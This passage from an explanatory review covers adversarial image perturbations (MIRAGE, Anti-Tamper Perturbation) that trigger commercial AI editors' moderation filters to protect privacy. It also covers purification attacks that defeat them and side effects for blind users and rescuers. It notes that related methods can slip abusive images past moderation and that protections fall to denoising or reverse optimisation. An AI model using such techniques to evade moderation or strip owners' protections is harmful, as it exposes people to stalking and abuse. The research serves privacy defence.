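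Nasery and colleagues ran up to 5,000 steps with a budget of 16/255. Like GeoShield, MIRAGE optimises the perturbation on the whole picture and random crops together. With a budget of 8/255, the crops raised Grok's refusal rate from 17% to 75%. At each step, MIRAGE also applies a random operation such as blur, resizing or JPEG compression, so that the perturbation still works after such changes.

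At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the method made the image editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI refuse to edit more than 88% of the pictures. Earlier methods that attack the generator had almost no effect on these editors. Nasery and colleagues call the perturbation imperceptible, although they report visible artefacts at higher budgets.

Blur, JPEG compression at 50% quality, halving the picture's size and a simulated screenshot did not affect the refusals. Among simple operations, the lowest refusal rate was 72%, when OpenAI's editor received a square crop with adjusted contrast and sharpness. MIRAGE survived compression far better than CCS, probably because it was optimized on compressed pictures and had twice the budget. The comparison is rough because the two methods have different aims.

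A refusal could also meet the strict standard for reading, because the same kind of filter, if placed in front of a chatbot, would block the caption and all follow-up questions at once. But Nasery and colleagues tested editing requests, and a provider may apply different rules to requests for descriptions. They mention earlier work that altered private images so that open question-answering models could not answer questions about them.

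### Purification and tamper checks

The most immediate objection to all these methods is that a stalker can purify the image, which means processing it to remove the perturbation. The stalker can make as many processed copies as they like and needs only one that the model can read. Compression takes the least computation, but redrawing the picture with a diffusion model is usually more effective.

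Nasery and colleagues tested stronger attacks on MIRAGE. When an open image editor first "denoised" the pictures, OpenAI's editor refused only about 56% of them. Another attack ran MIRAGE in reverse, using PGD to move the features away from the explicit examples. This reduced the refusal rate for Google's and xAI's editors to 12.5% but also degraded the pictures. Someone who edits the picture entirely on their own computer can avoid the filter.

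Li, Zong and colleagues, in *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation*, accept that purification will often remove a perturbation, so they try to detect the purification instead. Their Anti-Tamper Perturbation (ATP) combines an ordinary protective perturbation, which spoils images generated from a portrait, with a hidden message that purification destroys. A service that generates images checks the message first and refuses the portrait if too many of the message's bits are wrong.

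The message and the protection that ATP adds to a picture must not disturb each other. ATP divides the picture into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and converts each into frequency coefficients, which describe the block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. A secret random mask assigns half the coefficients to the message and half to the protection. Each coefficient affects every pixel in its block, so an attacker can't single out the protected pixels and clean only those.

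ATP stopped every attack that used resizing, JPEG compression or GridPure, a diffusion-based purifier. Li and colleagues count a refusal by the service as a success for ATP, so these results show that the service detected the processing, but not that the perturbation survived it. Attackers who knew only the mask or only the block settings also failed. Attackers who knew both got past the check, and ATP's success rate fell to 33%.

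All these tests concern personalised image generation with Stable Diffusion, not image description. Li and colleagues also note that ATP needs the service's cooperation and that attackers can still use their own devices, though they argue that the computing power needed to generate images deters some people. Computing power is less of a barrier to reading images, since small open vision-language models run on ordinary laptops.

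A photograph that never contained a message would presumably also fail ATP's check, so a service would have to refuse ordinary photographs or know in some other way which pictures their owners had protected. A photo-sharing site that compressed a protected portrait would also destroy its message. The service would then refuse the portrait, which would still suit the owner but would also prevent permitted edits.

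### Models that don't exist yet

A stalker can save a protected picture and wait for a better model, so protection that works today may not work next year. The private information may still matter then, since a person can live at the same address for decades.

Even a change to an existing system can affect how well a method works. MIRAGE's success against Grok fluctuated considerably between early and mid-June 2026, and Nasery and colleagues suspect that providers update their filters without announcing it. They reran all their experiments on a single day, 10 June, to get consistent figures. Wang and colleagues published results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in September 2026, when both models already had successors.

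Future models may share weaknesses with the public encoders that image owners use as surrogates. The transfer of attacks from CLIP to other encoders partly supports this, but CCS's protection carried over poorly from BAGEL to InternVL-U. Nasery and colleagues hope that moderation filters will change less than image generators because all providers look for similar forbidden content, though Grok's fluctuations count against this.

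Robust encoders make it harder for owners to protect their images, because training a model to resist adversarial alterations works regardless of who made them. The images that Malik and colleagues optimised on LLaVA with its original CLIP encoder hardly affected the version with the robust FARE encoder. An owner who used public CLIP as a surrogate could expect similarly weak results against a robust encoder.

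Optimising the changes on a robust encoder may help, since images altered using the FARE version also damaged the original model's captions. But the best robust models can still describe much of an image even after strong attacks that use full access to the model, which an image's owner rarely has.

Realistically, protective perturbations can only make misuse harder, which is the stated aim of Nasery and colleagues. They may discourage someone who would otherwise upload a photograph to a commercial service on impulse, but a determined stalker can process the picture, try several models or study it themselves.

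### Who else needs to read the picture

A blind person may use the same kind of model to find out what a friend has posted. If the model describes a protected portrait as "a patterned surface", the blind person doesn't learn what it shows and may have no way to tell that the description is wrong. A sighted stalker can see the error and try again. A perturbation that ruins every description can therefore do more harm to a blind friend, whom the owner wanted to include, than to a stalker.

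The owner can attach a written description to the picture. Programs that collect pictures can read the description too, but the owner decides what it reveals. For example, "Anna on her balcony with a book" gives a friend most of what matters but omits the street name. This doesn't help once someone copies the picture without its description.

Liu and colleagues warn that perturbing a photograph to move its features towards those of an unrelated picture can also disrupt the content classification that social media sites use for recommendations. Someone who shares abusive images could use the same technique to hide them from a moderation filter. Nasery and colleagues describe a related method that uses several CLIP encoders to get images past commercial models' moderation.

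MIRAGE creates the opposite risk because it makes innocent photographs look sexually explicit to a filter. A photo-sharing site with a similar filter might block the owner's upload or suspend their account, and a false alarm about a photograph of a child could have serious consequences. Someone could also alter a news photograph this way so that sites refuse to show it.

Nasery and colleagues expect providers to tolerate false alarms because missing harmful content is worse for them. That may be true while few people use MIRAGE. But if millions of harmless portraits triggered the filters, providers would have a strong reason to retrain them, and pictures already online could lose their protection.

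Hiding only the location should inconvenience legitimate users less, provided that the rest of the description stays accurate. But Wang and colleagues note that finding where a photograph was taken can speed up disaster response, and a rescue team that receives a protected picture of a flooded street would have as much trouble locating the street as a stalker would.
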